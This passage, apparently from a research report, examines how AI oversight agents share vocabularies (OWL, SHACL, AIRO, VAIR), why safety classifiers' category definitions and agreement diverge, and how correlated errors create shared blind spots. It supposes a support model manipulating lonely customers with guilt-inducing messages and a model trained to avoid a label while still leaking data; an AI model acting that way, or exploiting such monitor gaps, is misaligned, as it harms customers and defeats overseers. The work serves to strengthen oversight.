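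However, the shape applies to personal-data disclosures, while the finding lists event-31 only as a medical-record disclosure. SHACL validators follow explicit subclass links, but they don't have to support any other inference. Here the link has to be inferred from three separate statements, so a basic validator would skip event-31 and report no problem.

W3C's *SHACL 1.2 Core* (2026), a working draft that may eventually replace the 2017 standard, lets whoever writes a set of shapes declare which kind of inference the shapes depend on. A validator that doesn't support that inference must then signal a failure instead of checking the data without it.

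### Expressive definitions take longer to process

According to *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023), OWL 2 EL, a lightweight version of OWL, allows reasoning in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the ontology's size. The example's three statements fit within OWL 2 EL. For the much more expressive OWL 2 DL, the worst case is at least double-exponential. For example, 2 to the power of 2ⁿ is 16 when n is 2 and more than 10⁷⁷ when n is 8. Real ontologies are rarely this difficult, but an intervention agent that has to act quickly needs a time limit on reasoning or a simpler language.

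An oversight agent might need classes that even OWL 2 DL can't define. One example is disclosures whose recipient is someone other than the person concerned, which OWL 2 DL can't define because that means comparing two properties of the same event. Predicate logic can express this easily, but the form of it that Gruber's ontologies used was meant for publishing definitions, not for automated reasoning. SHACL can make the comparison when validating data. A shape for third-party disclosures could require `recipient` and `concerns` to have no value in common, which would catch a finding labelled as a third-party disclosure when Ana was told her own diagnosis.

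Combining OWL's inferences with SHACL's checks can also be slow. Oudshoorn, Ortiz and Šimkus proved that even for very simple ontologies, the worst-case time grows exponentially with the combined size of the ontology, the shapes and the data. If the ontology and shapes stay fixed, the time grows only polynomially with the size of the data. This second case would usually apply to oversight agents, because new findings would arrive steadily while the ontology changed only occasionally.

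In *Rewrite Once, Validate Anywhere*, Oudshoorn, Gorczyca and Arndt (2026) build the ontology into the shapes in advance. If every student is a person and every person needs a name, their software extends the name check to students. An ordinary validator can then check any new data without a reasoner.

A test on 1,500 randomly generated cases compared this method with the usual one, which runs a reasoner on the data first. Rewriting took 2.5 seconds on average, and three of the four validators then solved every case. The fourth solved only 41%, because the version tested couldn't handle deeply nested shapes. With the usual method, the best combination of reasoner and validator solved 88%, and its reasoner took 105 seconds on average. The usual method was faster on the easiest cases.

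The reasoners were at a disadvantage because they support far more of OWL than these cases needed. The rewriting method also excludes statements that something unnamed must exist, such as statement 1, that a disclosure reveals some medical record. That statement would be unnecessary if the evaluator identified the record in its finding.

Bonatti and colleagues had a stricter time limit, because some of SPECIAL's industrial partners needed each consent check to finish within a few hundred microseconds. In their policy language, this check is coNP-complete in general, so no known method is fast in every case. They proved that it can be done in polynomial time under a restriction that suited the project's uses, and built a specialised reasoner for it. An intervention agent that checks every reply before release would probably need a similar compromise.

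### AIRO and VAIR

The most developed ontology for AI risk is the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), designed to help organisations comply with the EU's AI Act. Its developers also maintain the Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR), which supplies more specific terms. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes both.

AIRO has 56 classes and 61 properties that link one thing to another. One half describes an AI system and its use, including its purpose, the sector, its users, and the people it affects. The other half describes risk, and a property called `hasRisk` connects the two. The main risk concepts could apply to the leak of Ana's diagnosis as follows:

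| AIRO concept | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Something that can give rise to a risk | The support model can read every customer's records |
| Vulnerability | A property that leaves a system open to a risk source | Nothing checks who will receive a reply |
| Consequence | The direct outcome of a risk | Ben learns Ana's diagnosis |
| Impact | The effect on people, society or the environment | Ana is distressed, or loses a job |
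| Risk control | A measure that detects, reduces or removes any of these | The privacy evaluator reads each reply |

Golpayegani and colleagues took definitions from the AI Act where it had them and filled the gaps mainly from international standards. Five concepts, including AI provider and AI deployer, come from the Act, and eight, including likelihood and vulnerability, come from ISO 31073, a risk management vocabulary.

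The two sources define risk differently. The Act defines it as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. ISO 31073 defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes positive effects and focuses on the organisation's own aims. AIRO uses a new definition limited to potential harm. It separates consequences from impacts so that an organisation can't describe a leak only in terms of its own losses.

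The developers revised AIRO as the AI Act went through seven versions, from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to the final law in July 2024. The main concepts barely changed, but the specific terms under them did, so the developers moved these terms into VAIR, which can be extended without changing AIRO. VAIR now has 402 classes, including 118 purposes for which people use AI.

Golpayegani and colleagues checked both ontologies for logical contradictions and ran a tool that looks for common design mistakes. The tool flagged some deliberate choices. For example, AIRO doesn't restrict what can have a risk, which makes it flexible but prevents a reasoner from inferring that whatever has a risk is an AI system. Many classes also aren't declared mutually exclusive, so a reasoner may not detect when a finding puts one thing in two incompatible categories.

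They also used AIRO and VAIR to describe three systems: an invented exam-monitoring tool, Uber's facial recognition check for drivers, and VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of repeated domestic violence. These examples show that the concepts can describe quite different systems, but not whether two people would describe the same system the same way. The developers acknowledge that they tested only a limited set of illustrative cases.

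A W3C community group has since added concepts from AIRO and VAIR to its Data Privacy Vocabulary (DPV), which originally covered personal data under the GDPR. The group created extensions for AI and the AI Act and expanded its existing ones for technology and risk. A privacy evaluator could therefore use one vocabulary to describe both the personal data and the AI system that leaked it. The group had to agree on each addition, which gave AIRO and VAIR some outside review.

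To measure uptake, the developers examined 63 works that cited AIRO and 58 that cited VAIR, including ten that cited both. Of these, 22 reused AIRO and 8 reused VAIR, though some only borrowed concepts from the documentation without loading the ontology into software. IBM used AIRO in its AI risk management tools. Only two works reused AIRO through DPV. This much reuse is substantial for a research ontology, but none of the reported uses was for communication between oversight agents.

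### Other vocabularies for AI risk

Most other collections are taxonomies. Golpayegani and colleagues describe IBM's AI risk atlas, which groups risks by origin: training data, inference, output, non-technical causes and AI agents. The atlas is published in a machine-readable form. The MIT AI Risk Repository is broader, with 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, classified by cause and by kind of harm. It is published as a spreadsheet, which suits a person looking for overlooked risks. A program could look up a label in it but couldn't draw inferences from it, because it has no formal definitions.

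Golpayegani and colleagues point out that the Artificial Intelligence Ontology, despite its name, is closer to a taxonomy because it has 444 concepts but no properties that relate them.

*A Supervisory-Evidence Ontology for Agentic AI under EU Law* (Janssen, 2026) comes closer to what an audit agent needs. The ontology has 23 main concepts, twelve for the agent's behaviour and eleven for the evidence. They are meant to answer a regulator's questions about an AI agent's action: who took it, on what authority, using which data, under which version of a policy, and with what human involvement. Seven of the concepts come from DPV or from PROV-O, W3C's ontology for provenance. SHACL shapes check, for example, whether a delegation was valid and whether the record shows that a revocation reached everyone it should have.

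The ontology has two sets of shapes because regulators differ. Profile A draws on the Dutch data protection authority's approach and relies on numbers. Profile B, which draws on French and German guidance, is stricter and relies on qualitative judgements. For example, if it is unclear whether a person meaningfully reviewed a decision or the AI system made it alone, the decision is more likely to count as fully automated under Profile B.

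In Janssen's method for classifying cases, a case's category can depend on a time limit. By default, the method treats a human review shorter than 60 seconds as symbolic, but the limit is 5 minutes for complex medical decisions and can be as low as 15 seconds for fraud alerts. Janssen notes that the default isn't in any law. If a person approves the support model's suspension after 40 seconds, the decision is classified as fully automated under the default but could count as reviewed under the limit for fraud alerts. A finding that uses such a category should therefore include the profile and the limit.

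This is a working paper by one consultant with a commercial interest in such specifications. When Janssen published it in April 2026, nobody had independently classified the cases and the software tests had not been run. Janssen also stresses that DPV is a community report that no European regulator has endorsed as an authoritative account of the GDPR.

### What live exchange would still need

The developers built these vocabularies for documentation and compliance. Ontology developers often begin with competency questions, which are ordinary-language questions that the finished ontology should be able to answer. The questions for AIRO and VAIR concern identifying high-risk systems, describing their intended purposes, documenting their risks and registering them in an EU database. None of these tasks involves one agent reporting an incident to another.

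VAIR, for example, has 118 purposes but only four consequences and five impacts, so an evaluator could describe the support model's job precisely but would have few terms for what went wrong. AIRO also has no core concepts for a finding, the agent that made it, the confidence in it or its withdrawal. Oversight agents could add these themselves, perhaps borrowing Janssen's concepts for evidence and revocation.

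Agents would also need numbered releases of VAIR to cite in the `category` field. Golpayegani and colleagues recorded every change publicly but didn't release a separate version for each draft of the Act, because they wanted one stable ontology that matched the final law. Agents also can't treat VAIR as a list of current legal categories, because it deliberately keeps some purposes that the final Act dropped from its list of high-risk uses.

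Agents need to share the ontology itself as well as name it in each message. *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) points out that FIPA's messages had a field naming the ontology, but the standard provided no way to reconcile the sender's and receiver's ontologies if the receiver didn't already have the same one. Oversight agents would need to download the right version, check its signature, and send a person any finding that contains a term they couldn't interpret.

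### Could a language model simply read the definitions?

A language model can usually recognize a medical record without being given a definition, and an operator can define "disclosure" in a paragraph of its prompt. In *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025), Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues argue that models now do most of the interpretation of messages that ontologies used to do. Neither A2A nor MCP requires a formal ontology, so developers can add a new capability by describing it in ordinary language.

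Earlier projects support their argument. The Semantic Web, a project to add machine-readable meaning to web pages, began in 2001, and five years later its founders acknowledged that the idea remained largely unrealised. Petrova and colleagues mainly blame the cost of annotating data and the lack of any business model to pay for it. Even agents that followed FIPA's standard needed extra agreements before they could work together. Simpler shared vocabularies did spread. By 2016, more than 31% of web pages used Schema.org, a common set of terms for things such as products and events.

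Petrova and colleagues also note that developers gave up the ability to verify how an agent interpreted a message. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) makes a related point about agents.json, a format for describing what an online service can do. The format relies on ordinary language for meaning, and ensuring that two agents interpret a description the same way remains an open problem. This matters more for oversight than for booking travel, because an auditor may have to establish why one agent suspended another.

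An ontology that a model invents as it goes is less precise than a shared one agreed in advance. *Semantic Bundling* (2026) describes this approach in AgentK, a tool that turns documents into graphs of linked facts. The labels were easy for people to read, but the model could phrase the same relationship in many ways. The paper presents this as a worthwhile trade-off when the goal is human understanding rather than exact queries. An intervention agent needs exact queries to find every personal-data disclosure, so inconsistent labels could cause it to miss some.

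No published experiment appears to compare oversight agents that share a formal ontology with agents that share only plain definitions. The nearest evidence is a test by Nair and colleagues, in which logic helped with baggage fees but hardly at all with workplace messages. It compared ways of applying rules within one system, so it doesn't show whether an ontology would help two agents understand each other.

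A language model would almost certainly make the inference about Ana's record correctly without OWL. The ontology is more useful for terms that reasonable readers interpret differently. For example, they may disagree about whether a customer's shopping history counts as health data if it includes insulin. The people who write the ontology can settle that question once, and every agent that loads the same version will apply their decision. A model that works from a plain definition may interpret it differently from one finding to the next.

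Developers can combine the two approaches. Under Gruber's definition, an ontology pairs each term with text for people to read and formal statements that limit how agents can use the term. The evaluator's language model can use the text to choose a term for what it found in the transcript, and the intervention agent's ordinary code can use the formal statements to work out which rules apply.

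## How do agents that use the same terms come to mean different things?

An ontology can settle which rules apply to a `PersonalDataDisclosure`, but each agent still has to decide which events belong in that class. If the privacy evaluator and the intervention agent classify events differently, a finding can be properly signed, pass the schema and still lead to a suspension that the evidence doesn't support. Most research on this problem is about content-safety classifiers, which label text as safe or unsafe and often name the kind of harm. They do similar work to the privacy evaluator but usually report to ordinary software, so the studies measure how often classifiers disagree, not what another agent would do as a result.

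### One label, several definitions

MLCommons, an industry association that develops AI benchmarks, wanted a common language for AI safety. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) defines the 12 hazard categories in the MLCommons taxonomy. Meta trained its classifier Llama Guard 4 on that taxonomy, but the classifier's model card, *Llama Guard 4 12B*, defines privacy differently from its prompting guide, *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. NVIDIA's own taxonomy, presented in *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), is partly based on an earlier version of the MLCommons taxonomy.

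| Source | What counts as a privacy violation | Does it cover Ana's diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Sensitive, non-public information that could undermine physical, digital or financial security | Unclear: the examples are home addresses, login credentials and bank details |
| Llama Guard 4 model card | Nearly the same, without examples | Unclear |
| Llama Guard 4 prompt guide | Sensitive personal information about private individuals | Yes |
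| Aegis 2.0 | Personal details, including names, addresses and health data | Yes |

Under AILuminate's definition, the answer depends on whether Ben's knowledge of the diagnosis could threaten Ana's finances, for example by reaching her employer. Read literally, Aegis's definition covers even a reply that greets Ana by name. Shaona Ghosh is the first author of both papers, so the difference isn't due to one group overlooking the other's work.

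The self-harm categories differ in whose words they cover. AILuminate's covers only responses from the AI system that enable, encourage or endorse self-harm. Aegis's also covers a person's own statement that they intend to hurt themselves. Suppose a customer tells the support model that they intend to hurt themselves, and the model replies with a crisis line number. Under Aegis, a finding of "self-harm" would correctly indicate that the customer needs help. An intervention agent that used AILuminate's definition would treat the same finding as evidence that the model had encouraged self-harm, and might suspend it mid-conversation.

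Short codes are even easier to misread. Llama Guard 4 uses S6 for specialised advice, but in Meta's guide to an earlier version, S6 meant privacy. In Aegis, it means suicide and self-harm, and NVIDIA kept that numbering for a later multilingual model. The example finding avoids this confusion because its `category` field names the vocabulary and version. The intervention agent also needs that version's definitions, or it will apply its own.

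### Why 90% agreement can be poor agreement

Suppose two agents each review 1,000 outputs and flag 100, and 50 of the flagged outputs are the same:

| | B flags | B doesn't flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A doesn't flag | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

They agree on 50 + 850 = 900 outputs, or 90%. But most outputs are harmless, so they would often agree by accident. If each flagged 100 at random, both would flag about 10 (0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000) and both would pass about 810 (0.9 × 0.9 × 1,000), which is 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the agents achieve:

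κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table also shows that when one agent flags an output, the other disagrees half the time. This rate matters more to the intervention agent than kappa does.

Kappa can be misleading too. *SalamahBench* (2026) reports that annotators who labelled the variety of Arabic in 1,440 responses agreed on 98.12%, yet kappa was 0.419. Nearly all the responses were in the same variety, so 27 disagreements were enough to lower kappa this much. Agents that compare their verdicts should therefore exchange the four counts in the table, so that they can calculate either measure.

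Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, had three classifiers judge the same responses. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models, in four settings that differed in which documents, if any, the models could consult. Kappa was 0.66 between Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, a classifier from the research institute Allen AI. It was 0.47 and 0.48 when Google's ShieldGemma was one of the pair. The overall rates looked similar, but the rates for particular harms did not:

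| Share of responses flagged | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All harms | 14.1% | 16.9% | 19.6% |
| Fraud and scams | 14.8% | 0.2% | 16.2% |
| Cyberattacks | 24.0% | 4.2% | 22.2% |
| Chemical weapons | 15.8% | 33.0% | 19.0% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but has no category specifically for fraud. Its "safe" verdict on a scam may therefore mean only that it has no rule against scams. Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted a response as unsafe if at least two classifiers flagged it. For scams, this meant in effect that Llama Guard and WildGuard both had to flag the response. An oversight agent should be able to answer "not covered", so that the receiver doesn't count a missing rule as a "safe" verdict.

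Judgements about a model's reasoning, which an audit agent might have to make, can be even less consistent. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), two classifiers judged whether models' stated reasoning was faithful in 10,276 cases. They agreed on 73.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.28. In cases that tested for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), kappa was 0.06, barely better than chance. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) points out that even high agreement wouldn't prove the labels were right, because two classifiers can make the same mistake.

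### Vague boundaries and human disagreement

People also disagree about the boundaries of these categories. NVIDIA's annotators agreed about 74% of the time, though they had more than 20 labels to choose from. In *SalamahBench*, annotators agreed on whether a response was safe in 85.83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.714.

*Guarding with Judgment* (2026) had two people choose whether to allow a request or answer, warn about it, send it for review or refuse it. They agreed on 85.51% of 27,819 cases. In 87% of their 4,032 disagreements, at least one person chose to allow or refuse, and the other 518 were between a warning and a review.

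Researchers differ on whether such disagreement is noise or reflects real differences in values. AILuminate's guidance aims to reduce it by requiring annotators to set aside their personal views. Annotators tend to treat ambiguous content as benign, and truly borderline cases go to further review. NVIDIA's team instead offered a "Needs Caution" label, which each developer can later count as safe or unsafe. The team expects users of a gaming chatbot, for example, to tolerate dark humour that wouldn't suit a business product. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) likewise notes that safety policies vary between cultures and uses. Letting each developer decide makes communication harder, because two companies could train classifiers on the same Aegis data and end up with different standards for the same labels.

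*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) found evidence of both. Four small, inexpensive models judged records of AI agents' behaviour against a written safety policy. Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, and three annotators confirmed which versions kept its meaning. If a model's verdict changes after a rewording that kept the meaning, on a case where strict and lenient human labels agree, a difference in values can't explain the change. Such changes made up 18% to 43% of each model's changed verdicts. Most of the others involved ambiguous cases or edits that did alter the policy's emphasis.

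Oversight agents could investigate a disputed case in a similar way. Each would first judge the case again, and a changed verdict would suggest noise. Each would then judge it using the other's definition. If they swap verdicts, they were applying different definitions, and a person has to choose which to use. If both keep their original verdicts, a definition may be vague or one agent may be misapplying it.

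### Different thresholds

Two agents can share a definition, and even rank every case in the same order, but require different amounts of evidence or harm before they flag a case. Weng and colleagues tested this by replacing a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for instance by changing "any violation" to "clear and significant violations". Between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all from unsafe to safe. They deliberately included many ambiguous cases, so the effect on ordinary cases would probably be smaller.

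*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes two classifiers that looked for controversial questions. Out of 7,795 questions, one flagged 87 and the other 1,052. They agreed on 87% of the questions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.094. Kappa was low mostly because the second classifier flagged far more questions, including 64 of the first one's 87. Even if it had flagged all 87, kappa would have been only 0.13. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that two agents understand a term differently.

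A difference in thresholds is easier to fix than a difference in definitions. The evaluator can send its score and the threshold it used, and the intervention agent can apply its own threshold to that score. This works only if the score means the same thing to both agents. A shared standard doesn't guarantee that, as the inconsistent severity ratings under CVSS showed.

### When a term's meaning drifts

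A label's meaning may change when someone revises the policy behind it, even if the label stays the same. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) listed 13 hazard categories, but version 1.0 had 12. Legal terms change too. AIRO's developers worked through seven versions of the EU's AI Act, and Golpayegani and colleagues note that the final law still allows amendments to its list of high-risk uses.

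Replacing the model can also change the verdicts, even if the policy stays the same. In Weng and colleagues' main experiment, pairs of models given the same cases agreed on 63% to 88% of them, so swapping one of these models for another could change 12% to 37% of verdicts. The models came from four different companies and the sample was unusually ambiguous, so a routine update might change fewer.

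Version numbers are the obvious remedy, but adding them to the policy text can change an evaluator's verdicts. When Weng and colleagues added irrelevant details such as version numbers and review notes, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe. Some of these changes were ordinary inconsistency, since GPT-5.4-mini, which had the highest figure, gave different verdicts 6.8% of the time even between identical runs. It would still be safer to record the version in the finding's `category` field and leave it out of the evaluator model's prompt.

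A version number also doesn't show how much has changed. Before the evaluator switches to a new model or policy, its operator should run the old and new versions on the same stored cases and send other agents the number of cases each version flagged. Then, if the new version flags twice as many, the intervention agent can avoid mistaking the update for a sudden rise in leaks.

### When agents translate between vocabularies

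Agents from different organisations may use separate ontologies that neither organisation wants to give up. Ontology matching finds links between the terms of two ontologies. Each link gives a pair of terms, the relation between them (such as equivalent, broader or narrower) and usually a confidence score. A matching program typically compares the terms' names, definitions and neighbouring terms, then chooses the best set of links. Some programs also use a reasoner to find links that would create contradictions.

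The main test of ontology alignment is the Ontology Alignment Evaluation Initiative (OAEI). *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies* (2026) describes it as an annual campaign whose tasks range from small ontologies about conferences to large biomedical ones. The paper also presents a track for defence and national security. Two of the track's eight proposed ontology pairs concern cybersecurity, the closest of its subjects to AI oversight.

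*Open Ontologies* (2026) reports an F1 of 0.832 on the OAEI's anatomy task but 0.438 on the conference task, even though the conference ontologies are smaller. The developer ran these tests outside the official campaign, where the best programs have scored above 0.9 on anatomy for years. Using a method that matched each term with at most one other raised the anatomy score from 0.182 to 0.832, while changing the weights on different kinds of evidence altered it by less than 0.004.

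Language models can take over some of the checking. *Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (2025) studies using them to check links that a conventional program is unsure about and that a human expert would otherwise have to review.

Wrong links often join terms that are closely related but not equivalent. In *The Science Data Lake* (2026), reviewers checked 300 links that a program had proposed based on similar meaning. All 50 in the highest similarity band were correct. In the next band, 51 of 100 joined equivalent terms, and the other 49 joined terms that were only related. A person might consider such a link good enough, but a reasoner treats the linked terms as equivalent.

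Suppose the evaluator uses a broad privacy category like Aegis's and the intervention agent a narrow one like AILuminate's. A matching program declares the two equivalent:

```
NameMention     ⊑  BroadPrivacy
NarrowPrivacy   ⊑  ReportableBreach
BroadPrivacy    ≡  NarrowPrivacy      (wrong)
```

The symbol ≡ means that each class is a kind of the other. A reasoner therefore concludes that mentioning a name is a privacy violation in the narrow sense, and so a reportable breach. Every reply that greets a customer by name then has to be reported. If the broad category has 20 narrower terms and the narrow one leads to five kinds of duty, this one link can create up to 100 false conclusions. A link to a third organisation's ontology would spread them further.

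The correct link here is NarrowPrivacy ⊑ BroadPrivacy. It lets the evaluator's privacy rules cover a leaked password that the intervention agent reports, without classifying greetings as breaches. *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub* (2026) describes a method that checks proposed links with a reasoner and downgrades any that are too strong. A reasoner can find a contradiction only if the ontologies rule something out, for example by stating that no greeting is a breach. AIRO leaves many classes free to overlap, so a reasoner could detect fewer contradictions with it.

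Links between safety taxonomies are often inexact. *Lost in Localization* (2025) mapped the categories of 11 classifiers and moderation services to one taxonomy to test them on the same benchmark. Microsoft's "Violence" category became "Violence or Misconduct", and OpenAI's category for threatening harassment became "Violence". For the more serious level of self-harm, *LionGuard 2* (2025) reports F1 scores on that benchmark of 24.6% for Amazon's service, 51.1% for OpenAI's and 65.7% for Microsoft's. Some of the difference may come from the services' own definitions or from the mapping, rather than from how well each service detects self-harm.

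### Misunderstandings in teams of agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identified 14 types of failure in seven popular frameworks, with close agreement between annotators (kappa of 0.88), according to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026). In one breakdown, about 42% of failures came from the specification or design, such as ambiguous roles. Another 37% were "inter-agent misalignment", which includes conflicting assumptions and information that never reached the agent that needed it. The rest involved checking the work or stopping at the wrong time. The dataset contains 1,642 records of agents' runs, according to *ToMAS* (2026).

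The 37% doesn't measure how often agents disagree about meaning. This category could include both an agent that misunderstands a definition and one that never receives it, while an ambiguous definition might be counted as a specification failure instead.

Research from October 2026 extends this work but doesn't give a more precise rate. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each hold private information, as oversight agents from different companies would, but its claims cover only which failures occur, not how often. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often the same misunderstandings do no harm.

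*Global Coherence* (2026) gives an exact condition under which every agent is right given the information it has, but the team is still wrong. In its tests, changing how the models ran didn't remove the predicted failures, but adding the missing information to the system did. Between oversight agents, that information could be the definition of a label. If the evaluator never sends the definition, a more capable intervention agent might not help.

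### Do the remedies work?

The most direct way to share a definition is to send the policy text with the label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a classifier, released in October 2025, that interprets whatever policy a developer supplies when it runs, instead of learning fixed categories in training. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduced ready-made policies for the classifier, so different developers can now give their classifiers the same text.

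OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes a test that gave gpt-oss-safeguard several policies at once and counted an answer as right only if it was correct under all of them. The model did better than the larger gpt-5-thinking. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, with 1,000 conversations and 3,000 policies of about 20 rules each, in which a model had to name exactly the rules that a conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best of the 15 models tested, succeeded in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% when exceptions and conditions linked the rules, and 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts.

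The scoring was strict, since one missing rule made the whole answer wrong, and newer models may do better. Invented concepts are also harder than most real policies, but they test whether a model follows the supplied definition when it can't rely on what it has already learned about a term. NVIDIA's team found that classifiers trained with full definitions didn't consistently beat those trained with only the category names, and suspected that the underlying model had already learned what the categories meant. That could be a problem if a company defines privacy more narrowly than usual.

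The wording of a policy can also change how a model applies it. Moving the policy's exceptions to the beginning, without changing its meaning, altered 9.1% of DeepSeek-V3.2's verdicts beyond its usual inconsistency. The larger GPT-5.6-sol showed no such effect from equivalent rewordings. Agents should therefore exchange the exact text rather than a summary, and the evaluator's justification should quote the clause it applied. *ConsisGuard* (2026) adds that a classifier's reasons must support its verdict and apply the policy correctly. A receiver needs the policy to check this.

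Shared test cases can reveal when agents interpret the same text differently. Both agents label the same conversations and compare the results before they rely on each other's findings. If 1% of conversations contain a leak, 100 random ones would include only about one, so the test set needs extra leaks and borderline cases, such as a diagnosis sent to a registered carer. The organisers should keep some cases secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts, so that developers can't tune their agents to the test. The agents also need a new test for each policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least affected by equivalent rewordings of Weng and colleagues' first policy, but the most affected by those of their second.

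No set of test cases covers everything, so the intervention agent also needs a way to ask what a finding means. It could send a `request` that names the case and the unclear term, asking, for example, whether "third party" includes a carer whose registration has expired. This works only if the agent notices the ambiguity, and failing to ask for clarification is one of the 14 failures that Cemri and colleagues identified. Developers can require the agent to ask whenever a finding falls in a category where the shared tests showed poor agreement. If the answer extends the definition, the definition's owner should add the answer to the next version and to the test cases. Otherwise the two agents will use a meaning that the audit agent doesn't have.

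## Does a common vocabulary make oversight agents fail together?

Suppose three oversight agents monitor a customer support model, using the same vocabulary and applying every term in the same way. The model starts sending guilt-inducing messages to lonely customers who try to cancel a subscription. The vocabulary covers privacy, fraud and self-harm but has no term for this, so none of the agents reports it, and their agreement hides the error.

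Independent agents rarely miss the same thing. If each of three agents misses 10% of harms and their misses are unrelated, all three miss only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%. Now suppose that a share g of harms falls outside the vocabulary and no agent reports those. If each of n agents misses a share p of the remaining harms, the share that all of them miss is:

g + (1 − g) × pⁿ

With g = 5%, p = 10% and three agents, this is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%.

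| Agents | Joint misses if every harm has a category | Joint misses if 5% of harms have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | Almost 0 | 5.0% |

Adding a fourth agent would lower the figure in the last column by less than 0.1 percentage points, while new categories that halved the gap would lower it to 2.6%. The 5% gap is only an illustration, and a real gap is hard to measure because it does not appear in the agents' reports.

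### How a vocabulary creates blind spots

An evaluator that finds a harm that the shared vocabulary has no term for may leave it out, because the schema rejects unlisted terms, or may report it under the nearest term. If it reports guilt-inducing messages as fraud, the intervention agent will look for a false statement, find none and dismiss the report.

In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, ShieldGemma's lack of a fraud category was visible only because the other two classifiers flagged scams that it passed. If all three had used ShieldGemma's categories, they would have labeled nearly every response safe.

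A classifier can also be confident about something that fits none of its categories. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel reported that an image classifier trained on handwritten digits, when given random noise, picked a digit with 91% confidence. The classifier had to divide 100% among the ten digits and had no option for "not a digit". A language model can describe something it has no label for, but not if it has to report through a schema that accepts only listed terms.

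In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every classification makes some things visible and leaves others out, and that people stop noticing the omissions once the system is in routine use. They describe a classification of nursing work that its designers created partly because hospital records left out much of what nurses did. An audit agent that counts findings by category has a similar problem, because a harm without a category is missing from its totals, just as if it had never happened.

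Classifiers from different developers can miss the same harms if they are trained on the same taxonomy. Meta's and NVIDIA's classifiers both draw on the MLCommons taxonomy, so they may share its omissions. A benchmark built on that taxonomy won't reveal them, because it has no test cases for the harms the taxonomy leaves out.

Judges can also share a misreading of a written standard. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised scoring models with general language models applying the same criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one specialised model's confident errors, and the judges agreed with each other more than with the human labels. The cause could be an overly literal reading, conventions the criteria left unstated, or similar training, but the data can't distinguish between these.

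If a central definition is wrong or has been tampered with, it misleads every agent that loads it. A signature on the vocabulary shows who published it, but not whether the definitions are sound. A category can also become a training target. For example, training the support model to reduce the number of reported disclosures may reward replies that avoid the label but still let Ben work out Ana's illness.

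### How often do models make the same mistakes?

Even without an agreed vocabulary, language models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, with 71 and 349 models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first and 42% on the second. Random choice would have given 33% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

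Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more. They used a stricter measure that corrects for chance agreement, as kappa does, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band.

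Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation reflects real accuracy, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was right more often on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). A privacy evaluator built on the same base model as the support model might be similarly lenient.

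Later tests of whole panels gave similar results. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

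where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. However many such judges an operator adds, the result can't exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

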